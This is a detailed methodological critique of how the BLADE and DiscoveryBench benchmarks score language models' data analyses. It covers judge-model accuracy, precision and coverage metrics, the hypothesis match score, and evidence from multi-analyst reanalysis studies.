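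The same reasoning applies to formulas. A label that combines "derive" with the two rating columns fits their average, their sum and the difference between them. The sum works as well as the average for testing an association, but the difference measures how much the raters disagreed, not skin tone. A label that combines "roll up" with the red-card column fits both a player's total red cards and their average per referee.

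The table sets out how the two rules would treat several pairs of steps according to their definitions.

| Expert | Model | Is the model's choice equivalent? | Value matching | Fuzzy matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages the ratings | Adds half of each rating | Yes | Match | Match |
| Averages the ratings | Adds the ratings | Yes, apart from scale | No match | Match |
| Averages the ratings | Subtracts one rating from the other | No | No match | Match |
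| Keeps rpg above 0.5 | Keeps rpg above 0.45 | Nearly | No match if any row falls between | Match |
| Keeps rpg above 0.5 | Keeps rpg below 0.5 | No | No match | Match |
| Drops unrated players, then averages | Averages, then drops unrated players | Yes | Match | No match for the averaging step |

Fuzzy matching is sometimes stricter than value matching. In the last row, it rejects an equivalent analysis because the graphs have different structures, while value matching accepts the analysis because the final columns agree.

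A builder could make the labels more exact without requiring identical values again. Adding a filter's direction to its label would separate "above 0.5" from "below 0.5" and still let a threshold of 0.45 match one of 0.5. For derived columns, a program could check the correlation between the two versions over the rows they share. The sum and the average of the ratings correlate perfectly, as do the two versions of body mass index, but the difference between the ratings would correlate much more weakly with their average. The builder would have to choose a cutoff for the correlation, which would again mean judging which measures are interchangeable.

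Both rules cover only the transformation function, but an analyst can also transform data inside the modelling function, for example by taking the logarithm of a column in a regression formula. Gu and colleagues convert the modelling function separately, into a description of the model and a list of columns, so a transformation there does not become a step in the graph. Two language models could therefore make the same decision and get different transformation scores because they put the transformation in different functions.

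### Statistical models

GPT-4o matches the statistical model in two steps. First, it reads the modelling function and writes a short description, such as "logistic regression", with the names of the columns in the model. Then it compares that description with the experts' descriptions. It is prompted to match two models only if they would lead to the same results on the same data. Logistic regression therefore matches a "binomial GLM with a logit link function", which is another name for the same model, but not linear regression.

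BLADE also prompts GPT-4o to ignore the variables when it compares the descriptions. BLADE compares the variables separately, using the matches it has already found between conceptual variables, so two logistic regressions with different controls still count as different.

Gu and colleagues chose this level of detail deliberately. They wanted to test how a model plans an analysis, and they note that the format could be extended to include code and hyperparameters, the settings that an analyst chooses before fitting a model. Until then, these choices can differ without affecting the match:

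- **Standard errors.** An analyst can often allow for repeated rows from the same player with one option in the command that fits the model. The estimate stays the same and the confidence interval changes, but both versions are a "Poisson regression".
- **The shape of a relationship.** A model may assume that the effect of age is a straight line or let it curve.
- **The role of the number of games.** An analyst can use it as an ordinary control or use it to turn red cards into a rate.
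- **Random effects.** Two analysts may both fit a "mixed-effects logistic regression", one with a term for each player and the other with terms for players and referees.
- **Prior distributions.** A Bayesian analyst must state what values of the effect are plausible before seeing the data, and a strong prior can move the estimate.

If GPT-4o mentions some of these details in its description, a match depends on whether the expert's description mentions them too. For example, a model that fits a "Poisson regression with clustered standard errors" could fail to match an expert's "Poisson regression" because the wording is more specific, even if the expert also clustered the standard errors.

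The sociologists' 486 models of the soccer data show roughly how much detail this loses. All 486 are logistic regressions, so BLADE could tell them apart only by their variables. Age, height, weight and position each have three options, but matching depends only on whether the variable is in the model, which leaves two. The choice between club, country and neither keeps its three options, and the share of matches won keeps its two. The 486 models therefore reduce to 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 96 that BLADE can distinguish. Many of the lost distinctions probably matter little, because the estimates were so similar, and BLADE can still detect the most influential choice, whether to control for club.

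The standard errors are a more serious omission. Ignoring repeated rows usually makes an estimate look more precise than it is, and that alone can lead an analyst to report a significant effect. The benchmark is meant to reward sound analysis, but it gives no credit here for avoiding this well-known mistake.

### How often GPT-4o is right

Two of the benchmark's authors independently reviewed 615 outputs from GPT-4o across several datasets, then resolved their disagreements. Gu and colleagues report GPT-4o's accuracy on each of its four tasks.

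| Job | Correct |
|---|---|
| Matching conceptual variables | 93% |
| Converting transformation code into steps | 97% |
| Converting modelling code into a description | 97% |
| Matching statistical models | 92% |

They consider these rates sufficient for the benchmark. The rates for converting code are high for a task that can go wrong in so many ways. But a score usually depends on more than one job, so the errors add up.

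To match a statistical model, GPT-4o must describe the code correctly and then match the description correctly. If errors in the two steps are independent, both are right in 0.97 × 0.92, or about 89%, of cases. Without independence, the figure ranges from 89%, if the errors never fall on the same submission, to 92%, if every wrong description is followed by a wrong match. Including the comparison of variables, at 93% accuracy and again assuming independence, gives 0.97 × 0.92 × 0.93, or about 83%. The share of correct final verdicts may be somewhat higher, since a slightly wrong description can still lead to the right match.

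Even with 89% accuracy, the benchmark score can be far off if most of the mistakes go in the same direction. Suppose 20 of 100 submitted models truly match the reference set and GPT-4o gets 11 verdicts wrong. The benchmark would report 9 matches if all 11 errors were missed matches, and 31 if all were false matches. Gu and colleagues do not report the two kinds of error separately, so the errors in the published rates could all go in either direction or cancel out.

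The 93% for conceptual variables is also hard to interpret because Gu and colleagues do not say what unit the reviewers counted. The reviewers may have marked each pair of variables. For the soccer question, a submission with four variables forms 64 pairs with the 16 in the reference set, and if each submitted variable matches one expert variable, only four of those pairs are matches. A judge model that never found a match would then be correct on 60 of the 64 pairs, or 94%. If the reviewers instead marked each complete response as right or wrong, 93% is impressive, because one mistake would make the whole response wrong.

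They also do not report how many of the 615 outputs belonged to each job. If the outputs were split equally, each rate would be based on about 154, and the 95% confidence interval for the 92% rate would run from about 87% to 95%.

The review method may favour GPT-4o. The reviewers checked answers it had already given, and its matching prompts require a written reason for every match. Reviewers can easily evaluate a match that GPT-4o listed, but to find one it missed they must compare the two lists from scratch, so they are more likely to overlook missed matches. In a stricter test, people would match the lists without seeing GPT-4o's answer, and the two sets of matches would then be compared.

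People can also misread modelling code. In a separate review of 56 output files, two of BLADE's analysts criticised GPT-3.5 for including interactions without main effects. Their example is the formula "eval ~ beauty * gender", which lets the effect of beauty on teaching evaluations depend on gender. The main effects here are the separate terms for beauty and gender. In statsmodels, the statistics library BLADE provides, the asterisk adds both of these terms along with the interaction, so the formula as printed does not have the fault. The original code may have been different, but the example shows why agreement with a human reviewer is an imperfect standard for a judge model.

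Errors could change the ranking if they depend on a model's style, rather than raising or lowering every score equally. GPT-4o, which is one of the models BLADE tests, might describe its own code more accurately than code from a model that writes in an unusual way. Gu and colleagues don't report how accurately GPT-4o describes each tested model's code, and those figures would be needed to rule this out.

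The rates also apply only to GPT-4o with the prompts that Gu and colleagues used. Users of the public package can choose another judge model in a settings file. A newer model may well be more accurate, but scores from different judges are not directly comparable, and anyone who changes the judge would need to repeat the validation.

For statistical models, a benchmark could depend much less on a judge. The prompt defines two models as the same if they give the same results on the same data, and a program can test that by running both and comparing the estimates and standard errors. This test would treat "logistic regression" and "binomial GLM with a logit link function" as identical without interpreting either name, and it would detect a missing correction for repeated rows. The builder would need runnable code for every expert model, whereas BLADE matches against descriptions in words. The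 test would also have to allow for some differences in results when methods involve random sampling.

A similar check would work for converting transformation code. A program could run the model's original function and GPT-4o's rewritten steps on the same data and compare the final tables. If they differed, the conversion would be wrong, and a person could review it. The check would miss a step that computes the right values but is labeled with the wrong columns, an error that affects fuzzy matching.

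Conceptual variables can't be tested this way, because nobody can run "player physicality" and "the player's build" to see if they agree. The builder still needs a judge for these variables, and could measure the judge's reliability on pairs whose answer is known in advance. These pairs should include near misses, such as a player's position and a player's physicality, or a referee's experience and the number of games the referee shared with a player. A judge that handles only the obvious pairs well would score high on a random sample but fail on the cases where analysts' choices differ.

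## Turning matches into a score

After matching, each run is a list of decisions, some of which appear in the experts' reference set. Gu and colleagues calculate two measures from these lists. Precision is the share of a model's decisions that match the reference set, and coverage@k is the share of the reference set that the model finds over k runs. They combine the two into a single score, F1.

### Precision, coverage and F1

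Gu and colleagues calculate these measures separately for conceptual variables, transformations and statistical models.

- **Precision** is the number of decisions in a run that match the reference set, divided by the number of decisions in the run.
- **Average precision** is the mean precision of all the runs.
- **Coverage@k** takes k randomly chosen runs, counts the different reference decisions that at least one of them matched, and divides by the size of the reference set.
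- **F1** is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × average precision × coverage@k ÷ (average precision + coverage@k).

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and coverage, so it stays close to the smaller of the two. A model with a precision of 1.0 and a coverage of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18, though the ordinary average is 0.55.

Suppose the reference set for one question has 20 transformations. Two models each make ten runs, and every run submits 8 transformations, of which 6 match. One model submits the same analysis every time, so its ten runs match the same 6 transformations. The other changes its analysis between runs, and its ten runs together match 14 of the 20.

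| Model | Average precision | Coverage@10 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 6/8 = 0.75 | 6/20 = 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Varied | 6/8 = 0.75 | 14/20 = 0.70 | 0.72 |

The gap depends entirely on pooling the runs. With k = 1, both models would have a coverage of 0.30 and an F1 of 0.43.

Gu and colleagues give two reasons for choosing k = 10. They judged by hand that ten runs adequately cover the conceptual variables and transformations for every dataset. Ten runs also resemble a realistic study in which ten analysts work on the same question.

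Ten runs may be too few for the soccer question, which has 77 transformations. If each submitted step matches one listed transformation, each run would need to match almost eight new ones on average to cover them all. An analysis that only drops the unrated players and averages the two ratings has two steps, so ten analyses of that length could cover at most 20 of the 77, or 26%.

The result also depends on which ten runs go into the pool. Gu and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation 1,000 times, each time drawing runs at random from those they recorded, and report the mean F1 with a 95% confidence interval. A draw can include the same run more than once, and duplicates add nothing to coverage. Ten draws contain about nine different runs on average from the 40 one-turn runs but only about eight from the agent's 20, which puts the agent at a slight disadvantage. The interval reflects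 only the differences between runs and doesn't account for sound decisions missing from the reference set.

Users of the package that Gu and colleagues released should check its settings before comparing their results with the published ones. The package makes 10 runs by default, but the definition of coverage@10 assumes more than 10. Its list of k values for "diversity metrics" is also empty by default, so users apparently have to request coverage@10 themselves.

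### A different denominator for statistical models

Each run submits only one statistical model, so ten runs can match at most ten of the 41 modelling decisions in the soccer question's reference set. Dividing by 41 would limit coverage to 24%, even if every run matched a different decision. For statistical models, Gu and colleagues therefore divide by the number of runs (k) or the size of the reference set, whichever is smaller, so the denominator for the soccer question is 10.

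This makes full coverage possible, but only if a language model's ten runs fit ten different accepted models. If all ten runs fit the same accepted model, precision is 1.0 and coverage is 0.1, so F1 is 0.18. If two runs fit two different accepted models and the other eight fit models that the experts did not list, precision and coverage are both 0.2. F1 is then also 0.2, slightly higher than in the first case, even though eight of the runs did not match an accepted model.

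BLADE's project page has real examples of both patterns in ten GPT-4o analyses of the soccer question, five from the one-turn setting and five from the agent. All five one-turn analyses fit a linear regression to the average skin-tone rating. Two are identical and two others differ only in how they handle missing ratings, so BLADE would count three different modelling decisions. The agent's five analyses include a Poisson regression, a logistic regression and linear regressions with different controls, and BLADE would count five different decisions.

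If the experts had accepted all ten, precision would be 1.0 in both settings. Coverage@5 would be 0.6 for the one-turn analyses and 1.0 for the agent's, giving F1 scores of 0.75 and 1.0. These are selected examples, so they do not show how often each pattern occurs.

### Sound choices that are missing from the list

In the invented example, two of the consistent model's eight transformations match nothing in the reference set, and BLADE counts them as errors, though they may be sound choices that no expert listed. Adding them would increase the reference set to 22 decisions. The model's precision would then be 8/8 = 1.0, its coverage 8/22 = 0.36 and its F1 0.53 instead of 0.43, although its analysis would be the same.

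If the varied model made neither of the two added decisions, the larger set would lower its coverage to 14/22 = 0.64 and its F1 from 0.72 to 0.69. The gap between the two models would shrink by about half. An incomplete reference set therefore understates the precision of models that make sound but unlisted choices, and overstates the coverage of models that make only listed choices.

Holding out one analyst at a time tests completeness, and it also gives a rough idea of the highest precision a model can reach. In the invented test with five analysts, the other four had listed 78% of the held-out analyst's decisions. A new analyst of the same kind would therefore have a precision of about 0.78 even without making any mistakes, and an equally good language model would do no better.

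The missing decisions affect some models more than others. Models lose little credit if they stick to textbook steps, which any group of trained analysts will have listed, but more if they use unusual knowledge about primates or referees. GPT-4 proposed some of the decisions that the experts reviewed, so the list may also include more of the decisions that models similar to GPT-4 tend to make.

### Whether a model should get credit for variety

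The main argument for rewarding variety is that researchers often need to know how much a result depends on the analyst's choices. If a language model replaced the 29 teams of analysts in the soccer study and fitted the same regression 29 times, the identical odds ratios would make the result look much more certain than it is. This problem would show up in the model's coverage but not in its precision. Low coverage can also reveal that a model can use only one method and happens to be tested on data that suit it.

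However, most people who ask a model to analyse their data want one good analysis. In the example, a model that submitted the same 8 transformations every time and matched all of them would have a coverage of 8/20 = 0.40 and an F1 of 0.57. A model that matched only 4 out of 8 in each run would have a slightly higher F1, 0.58, if its runs together matched 14 of the 20. Each of BLADE's own analysts would also have limited coverage, since a careful person who answers the same question ten times will probably do much the same analysis each time.

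Some accepted options are also better than others. A model that always uses the average of the two skin-tone ratings, because it is the better measure, will score lower on coverage if the reference set also lists the single ratings.

The extra randomness in BLADE's runs can make a model's analyses more varied, and so raise coverage, without improving the model's understanding of the data. Varied analyses can also be unsound. One of the agent's five analyses on the project page controls for the number of goals a player scored, which biases the estimate if the question is about discrimination. One of the one-turn analyses controls for yellow cards, although a biased referee might give more of those too.

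Coverage is useful for judging a model meant to replace a group of analysts, but it is a poor measure of a model meant to give one answer. A benchmark could test the two abilities separately by asking for the best analysis in one task and ten different defensible analyses in another. In BLADE, each run is separate, so a model cannot see its earlier analyses and deliberately choose a different one.

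Coverage also doesn't measure how good each run was. The varied model's ten runs made 60 matches with 14 decisions, so on average more than four runs matched each decision. Removing an excellent run might not change coverage, but removing a poor run would lower it if no other run had matched one of its decisions. Someone choosing the best of the ten analyses would have to rely on precision, and anyone using F1 as a training reward would have to decide how to divide the credit among the runs.

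### Runs that fail or contain nothing

Gu and colleagues give a run zero matches if its code fails, and still include it when they calculate coverage. If two of the consistent model's ten runs crashed, its average precision would fall from 0.75 to 0.60. Its coverage would stay at 0.30, because the other eight runs match the same decisions, and its F1 would be 0.40. The varied model could also lose coverage, if its failed runs would have matched decisions that no other run matched.

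This rule makes sense for someone who needs working code, but it combines two abilities in the precision score. A model that makes excellent choices but often misspells column names can have the same precision as one that writes perfect code for mediocre choices.

A run can also succeed without making any transformations. Gu and colleagues found many such runs, especially from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and listed them separately from failed runs. Precision for these runs is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined, so the result depends on the convention in the scoring code. If half of a model's runs have no transformations and the other half have a precision of 0.75, the model's average precision is 0.375 if the code counts the empty runs as 0, and 0.75 if it leaves them out.

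| Treatment of empty runs | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Count as 0 | 0.38 |
| Leave out | 0.75 |
| Count as 1 | 0.88 |

None of these treatments is right for every dataset. Submitting no transformations is a mistake if the data have missing ratings, but it may be reasonable if the columns are ready to use. A user can check which convention the released package follows by scoring a set of runs with and without an empty run.

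### Combining the three kinds of decision

To get one score per language model, Gu and colleagues first average precision and coverage over the 12 datasets for each kind of decision. They then calculate an F1 score for each kind and take a weighted average of the three F1 scores. Each kind is weighted by its number of decisions in the reference set, except that statistical models count for at most ten. If that limit applies separately to each dataset, as it does for coverage, the total weight of statistical models is at most 120.

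| Kind of decision | Number in the reference set | Weight | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual variables | 118 | 118 | At least 24% |
| Transformations | 246 | 246 | At least 51% |
| Statistical models | 172 | At most 120 | At most 25% |

Transformations thus make up about half of the score or slightly more. A language model with perfect scores for conceptual variables and transformations would have an overall F1 of about 0.75 even if it never chose an acceptable statistical model.

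The number of decisions on a list is a weak guide to how much they matter, because it depends partly on how finely the benchmark divides an analysis and how hard the analysts searched for alternatives. The soccer question has 77 of the 246 transformations. If the analysts had listed 24 for it, as they did for the dyslexia question, transformations' share would fall from 51% to 45%. That would change every model's overall score, even though its work on the other 11 datasets would be the same.

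Averaging precision and coverage over the datasets before calculating F1 can also hide uneven performance. Suppose a model has a precision of 1.0 and a coverage of 0.2 on one dataset, and the reverse on another. Its F1 is 0.33 on each, but both measures average 0.6, which gives an F1 of 0.60. Calculating F1 for each dataset and then averaging would avoid this.

### When acceptable parts make an unacceptable whole

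A submission can match an expert's choice at each decision and still be a bad analysis. BLADE ties each of the experts' statistical models to a single series of transformations, but a submission can earn credit for one expert's transformations and another expert's model.

Suppose two experts want to account for players with more games having more chances to get a red card. One divides each player's red cards by games and fits a linear regression to the rate. The other keeps the number of red cards and fits a Poisson regression that uses games to account for playing time. Both approaches are reasonable, but a language model might combine them by dividing by games and then using games again in the Poisson regression. That corrects for playing time twice and implies that expected red cards rise with the square of the number of games. Under the published matching rules, the division would match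 the first expert's transformation and the regression would match the second expert's model, so the run could earn full credit for an analysis that neither expert would defend.

Gu and colleagues do not report how often experts would reject a high-scoring run when judging it as a complete analysis. Experts could read a sample of these runs and count how many they would reject.

A stricter scoring rule could compare each run with one expert's analysis at a time and keep the best result. If four of a run's six matches came from one expert and two from another, its precision would fall from 0.75 to 0.50. But this would also penalise sound combinations that no expert used. A more targeted solution would be to list decisions that should not be combined, such as the two corrections for playing time. Simonsohn and colleagues similarly remove invalid combinations from a specification curve.

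### Ways to improve the score

Several changes to the scoring could reduce the damage from an incomplete reference set. The table shows three of them applied to the consistent model, whose two unmatched transformations might be sound or errors. The vote-based scores are calculated assuming that all five experts approved the 20 listed transformations, and that each unmatched one got four votes if it is sound and one if it is an error.

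| Scoring rule | F1 if both are sound | F1 if both are errors |
|---|---|---|
| BLADE's rule | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Experts review unmatched decisions and add the ones they approve | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Only decisions that experts have rejected count against precision (these two are unreviewed) | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Credit is proportional to expert votes | 0.51 | 0.45 |

Reviewing unmatched decisions separates the two cases best. Gu and colleagues did something close to this with GPT-4's proposals while building BLADE, and a builder could do the same with tested models' decisions. Ten runs with two unmatched transformations each would give the experts at most 20 to review per question. That is about half as many as each of BLADE's analysts reviewed from GPT-4, but the number grows with every new model. The builder would have to review unmatched decisions from all the models, because reviewing only one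 model's would raise its score and could lower the others'. The builder would also have to rescore every earlier model after each addition.

Counting only rejected decisions as errors takes less work, because unreviewed decisions don't affect precision. BLADE already has some of the necessary labels, since its multiple-choice questions treat certain decisions as unjustifiable. But a model could add any number of strange steps without losing precision, as long as no expert had reviewed them. A benchmark that used this rule would also have to report what share of each model's decisions had no label.

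Weighting by votes would suit disputed choices such as controlling for a player's club. A decision with three votes out of five would earn 0.6 of a match, whereas a unanimity rule would give it nothing. The builder would need votes that the experts cast before they discussed the decisions. However, votes measure popularity, and a specialist's good idea may get only one vote. A decision that nobody proposed would still earn no credit.

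Reporting precision and coverage separately would make the result easier to interpret, though it would not make the list more complete. Gu and colleagues report both for each kind of decision but summarise each model's overall performance with the combined F1. In the invented example, the separate figures show that the two models' individual runs match the list equally well and that only the variety of the runs differs. F1 scores of 0.43 and 0.72 could lead a reader to think the varied model produces much better analyses.

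A benchmark could also report precision as a range. The consistent model's precision is 0.75 if both of its unmatched decisions are errors and 1.0 if both are sound. If a model makes many different unmatched decisions, experts could narrow the range by reviewing a random sample of them. If they found 30% of the sample sound, a precision of 0.75 would rise to about 0.83.

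## Accepting any method but only one conclusion: DiscoveryBench

DiscoveryBench scores only the conclusion, so it avoids the gaps in BLADE's reference set. But a sound analysis that reaches a different conclusion can score zero, so the scoring is fair only if each question has one right answer.

### Making the tasks

Majumder and colleagues built the 264 real tasks from published findings that they could reproduce. For some, they started with well-known public data, such as the US National Longitudinal Surveys, World Bank statistics and a global database of plant and animal records. They picked papers that used these data and described their methods, then rebuilt the analyses in Python. A paper based on the surveys took 15 to 40 hours of work, and one based on the plant and animal records took up to 90. About 30% of the attempts failed.

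For other tasks, they started with published code. They looked at 785 entries in Zenodo, a public research repository, and found that more than 85% had missing code, code that was hard to translate into Python, or data that were not open. They shortlisted 14 entries and kept three.

The 264 tasks are based on only 158 different hypotheses. Sometimes one finding produced both an easy and a hard task. The easy one might give the model a column for body mass index, while the hard one gives only height and weight. In 114 tasks, the model must use more than one dataset, sometimes as many as six.

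Each question leaves out one part of a finding. The question about socioeconomic status and college degrees leaves out the relationship. An archaeology question leaves out the context, which is the century in which house sizes and daggers decreased together for the second time. Leaving out a variable from the college finding might give a question like "Which family characteristic has a larger effect on completing a degree for women than for men?" Such questions seem the most likely to have several right answers, since family income and parents' education might both fit. Majumder and colleagues state that they ensured each question has only one answer, but they describe no test of this, such as giving the questions to analysts who had not read the papers.

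The 903 synthetic tasks cover methods that were hard to reproduce from papers, such as nonlinear regression. A language model proposes a field, such as astronomy, and a target variable, such as how visible a galaxy is. It then writes a formula that computes the target from other variables, such as the galaxy's distance and colour. It may write another formula that computes colour from the galaxy's size and the density of its stars. A program draws random values for the variables that have no formula and computes the rest from them. It then adds noise and deletes some values to imitate real data.

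A single answer is easier to defend for these tasks because a known formula produced the data, but two different hypotheses can still both be true. The 2024 preprint gives one hypothesis that explains visibility by distance and colour, and another that explains it by distance, size and density. If a task's table had columns for all of these, a model could correctly state either hypothesis, but only one would fully match the gold hypothesis.

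### The hypothesis match score

Majumder and colleagues compare only the hypotheses, not the methods used to reach them, because several methods can lead to the same hypothesis. This is a good reason not to penalise an unusual method, but the scoring also assumes that all sound methods lead to the same hypothesis, which does not follow.

The comparison gives a hypothesis match score (HMS) from 0 to 100. In the 2024 preprint, GPT-4 first splits the gold hypothesis and the model's hypothesis into smaller statements, each with its own context. It then pairs the statements whose contexts match. The score has three components:

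- **Context F1** combines the share of the model's contexts that match a gold context with the share of gold contexts that the model found.
- **Variable F1** does the same for the variables in each matched pair.
- **The relationship score** is 100 if the two relationships are the same, 50 if the model's is more general but includes the gold one, and 0 otherwise.

The formula is:

HMS = context F1 × the average, over matched pairs, of (variable F1 × relationship score)

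Suppose the gold hypothesis is that wages increased linearly with schooling and test scores from 1980 to 1999, but levelled off at high values of both from 2000 to 2019. The model's answer is that wages were related to schooling and age from 1980 to 1999.

- The model's only context is correct, but it found one of the two gold contexts. Context F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 ÷ (1 + 0.5) = 0.67.
- Each statement has three variables, including wages, and they share two. Variable F1 is 0.67.
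- "Related to" is more general than "rose in a straight line", so the relationship score is 50.

The HMS is 0.67 × 0.67 × 50, or about 22.

The formula changed in the version published at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. GPT-4 no longer splits the hypotheses into smaller statements. It extracts one context from each hypothesis and decides whether the two match, yes or no:

HMS = context match (0 or 1) × variable F1 × relationship score

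Contexts therefore no longer earn partial credit. In the wage example, which scored 22 under the old method, the model would now get 0 if GPT-4 marked one period as not matching two, and about 33 if it marked them as a match.

The two formulas agree when each hypothesis has only one context. On other tasks they can differ a lot, so a published HMS is hard to interpret without knowing which formula produced it. For example, GPT-4o writing all its code at once scored 15.5 on the real tasks in the preprint and 20.9 in the conference version, though things other than the formula may also have changed.

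### Sound answers that lose points

The score is the product of all its components, so a zero for the context or the relationship makes the score zero. The table shows scores for three invented answers, each from an analysis that a competent researcher could defend. Each hypothesis has one context, so both formulas give the same result.

| How the model's answer differs from the gold hypothesis | Context | Variable F1 | Relationship | HMS |
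|---|---|---|---|---|
| A further control reverses the relationship | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| It names three variables in addition to the two gold ones | 1 | 0.57 | 100 | 57 |
| It covers a different but reasonable subgroup | 0 | 1 | 100 | 0 |

In the college example, an analyst might also control for school test scores and find that family background has a larger effect for men than for women. Family background may affect test scores, which in turn affect who completes a degree. Controlling for test scores removes that part of the effect, so the analyst estimates a different quantity. The question does not specify which quantity to estimate, but this analyst would score 0.

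A real task in biology led to a similar conflict, except that the gold analysis had more variables than the agent's. The question was how the rate at which body elongation evolves relates to the rate at which new species form. The gold hypothesis is that there is no significant relationship. The agent ran a simpler analysis, reported a significant positive relationship that explained about 17.8% of the variation in speciation rates, and scored 0.

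Majumder and colleagues criticize the agent for not taking the other predictors into account, for example with a multivariate regression. That is fair if the question is about the relationship with the other predictors held constant. But the agent was asked only for "the nature of the relationship", and it may have described the simple association correctly. Naming the other predictors in the question would have removed the ambiguity.

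The second row of the table shows how a model can lose points by reporting its controls. The model names five variables, including both of those in the gold hypothesis, so its recall is 1 but its precision is only 2/5, which gives an F1 of 0.57. A model that ran the same regression but left the controls out of its answer could score 100, even though readers need to know the controls to interpret the estimate.

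For the third row, the gold hypothesis might be about men over 30, while the model studies men over 25 because most of them have finished their education by then. If GPT-4 classifies the contexts as different, the score is 0, even if everything else is the same. GPT-4 does accept some differences in wording. For the archaeology question, it gave full marks to an agent that answered "the 10th century BCE" when the gold hypothesis said "around 1000 BCE". But those dates are nearly the same, whereas men over 25 and men over 30 are different samples.

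A model can also lose points for an answer that is right but not detailed enough. One task is to find the format people use most often to document the requirements of software that includes machine learning. The gold answer is notebooks, with a share of 46.504% (confidence interval 46.129% to 46.879%). An agent that answered "notebooks" scored 50 because it didn't report the percentage and its significance.

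Majumder and colleagues deliberately made the gold hypotheses this specific. They argue that a model is then very unlikely to reach the correct answer by luck or by an invalid method, since it might guess that a correlation is positive but could not guess its exact value. But this specificity also makes it more likely that a sound alternative analysis will be marked wrong, because two good analysts are more likely to agree that an effect is positive than to get the same coefficient.

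It is also unclear how strictly GPT-4 checks the numbers. The prompt for comparing relationships gives an example scale from "there exists a relationship" to "positive AND linear", but no rule for a coefficient that is close but not equal to the gold value.

Majumder and colleagues cite the agents' low scores as further evidence that shortcuts do not work. But scores would also be low if the benchmark rejected many sound answers. Guessing can earn some credit, since Llama-3 scored 11.5 on the real tasks without seeing any data.

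### What the judge model sees

Two of the benchmark's authors checked GPT-4's work on 200 examples. They found it correct 97% of the time when extracting contexts, 99% when matching them, 94% when extracting variables and 99% when comparing relationships. If the errors are independent, all four steps are correct in about 89% of cases.

In another test, three people compared 100 pairs of model answers and chose the answer in each pair that was closer to the gold hypothesis. The majority choice agreed with the HMS ranking 95% of the time. This is good evidence that HMS measures closeness to the gold hypothesis. The test can't show whether an answer far from the gold hypothesis was a sound reading of the data, because nobody asked the annotators to judge that.

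When GPT-4 compares the variables and relationships in the two hypotheses, its prompt also includes the question, a description of the data and, if available, both workflows, which are summaries of the steps that led to each hypothesis. The prompt can therefore reveal to GPT-4 whether the model under test used the published method, even though the score is supposed to depend only on the conclusion. The prompt for matching contexts does not include the workflows.

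This could favour the published method in borderline cases. Suppose two models answer that "socioeconomic status matters more for women", and GPT-4 must grade this as either the same as the gold relationship or a more general version of it. If one model used the same regression as the published paper, GPT-4 might count that as a sign of agreement and give it 100, but give the other model 50 for the same sentence.

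The workflows can also make the comparison fairer. A column name may be hard to interpret on its own, and the workflow can show that the column measures the same thing as a variable in the gold hypothesis. This may help a model that used an unusual method as much as one that followed the paper.

Majumder and colleagues do not report how much the workflows affect the score, but a user could easily test this by scoring the same answers with and without them, since they are optional in the evaluation tool. A stronger test would replace the gold workflow with another sound workflow that leads to the same hypothesis. Any change in the score beyond GPT-4's random variation would then come from the difference in method.

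### Whether a published finding can be the only right answer

Majumder and colleagues give several reasons to trust the gold hypotheses. Most of the source papers are highly cited and peer-reviewed. They report using only papers with complete published code that they could reuse directly. Economists with PhDs checked the economics and sociology tasks, and the benchmark's authors relied on their own expertise for machine learning engineering. They also set a modest goal of testing whether a system can rediscover known findings, as a first step towards making new ones.

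Rediscovery is a sensible place to start, because checking a new finding is slow and needs specialists. Some of the other reasons are weaker. The claim about code fits poorly with the rest of the paper, which describes rebuilding some analyses from scratch by interpreting the text. One of the sociology sources is from 1982, long before researchers routinely shared code online. For biology, archaeology and meta-science (research about research), the paper mentions no outside experts. Peer reviewers never saw the hypotheses that Majumder and colleagues derived themselves.

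Even a perfect reproduction of a published analysis would not show that other sound analyses of the same data agree with it. Several large projects have measured how often such analyses agree.

In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel and colleagues collected 504 reanalyses of 100 published claims. The analysts reached the same conclusion as the original paper in 74% of the reanalyses, found no effect or an inconclusive result in 24%, and found the opposite effect in 2%. All the analysts of a claim agreed with the original conclusion for only 34 of the 100 claims.

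These claims resemble DiscoveryBench's gold hypotheses in that the project dropped papers whose results it had tried and failed to reproduce. After each analyst had reached a conclusion freely, the organisers tried to narrow the task with instructions that singled out one result in the paper, for example by stating which data or measure to use. The analyst then had to produce one estimate. The organisers converted the estimates to Cohen's d, which expresses a difference between groups in standard deviations. Of the 396 estimates they could compare with an original estimate, 34% were within 0.05 of it and 57% were within 0.20.

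The analysts' numbers therefore differed even though the questions were narrow. This matters for DiscoveryBench because its questions are also narrow and its gold hypotheses often contain exact numbers.

Many of DiscoveryBench's tasks use observational data, such as surveys, national statistics and archaeological records. In the reanalysis project, all the analysts confirmed the original claim for nearly half of the experimental studies but for less than a third of the observational ones. Aczel and colleagues suggest that experiments leave analysts fewer choices.

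Aczel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the disagreement may come from mistakes rather than legitimate divergence. But analysts who rated their own expertise higher were no more likely to confirm the original result, and analyses that peers rated as high quality did not agree with it more often than those rated as medium. The analysts had also read the original papers, which could have drawn them towards the published method or encouraged them to try something new. The true rate of agreement between independent analysts could therefore be higher or lower than 74%.

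Brodeur and colleagues (2026) report somewhat more favourable results in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, which examined 110 articles from leading journals that require authors to share data and code. More than 85% of the claims were computationally reproducible. When the researchers varied the analyses, 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant and in the same direction, and the median effect was 99% of the original.

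The typical estimate therefore hardly changed, but more than a quarter of the significant ones lost their significance or changed direction. A small change in an estimate can move it across the threshold for significance. DiscoveryBench can treat that as a completely different relationship, as it did in the biology task. More experienced research teams also found less robustness, which makes it harder to blame the differences on inexperienced analysts.

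Other evidence helps identify which tasks are most at risk. Huntington-Klein, Portner and McCarthy (2025), in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, had 146 teams estimate the effect of a policy three times from the same data. They measured spread by the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the estimates.

| What the teams had to follow | Interquartile range of the estimates |
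|---|---|
| Few constraints | 3.1 percentage points |
| A shared research design | 4.0 percentage points |
| A shared research design and data that were already clean | 2.4 percentage points |

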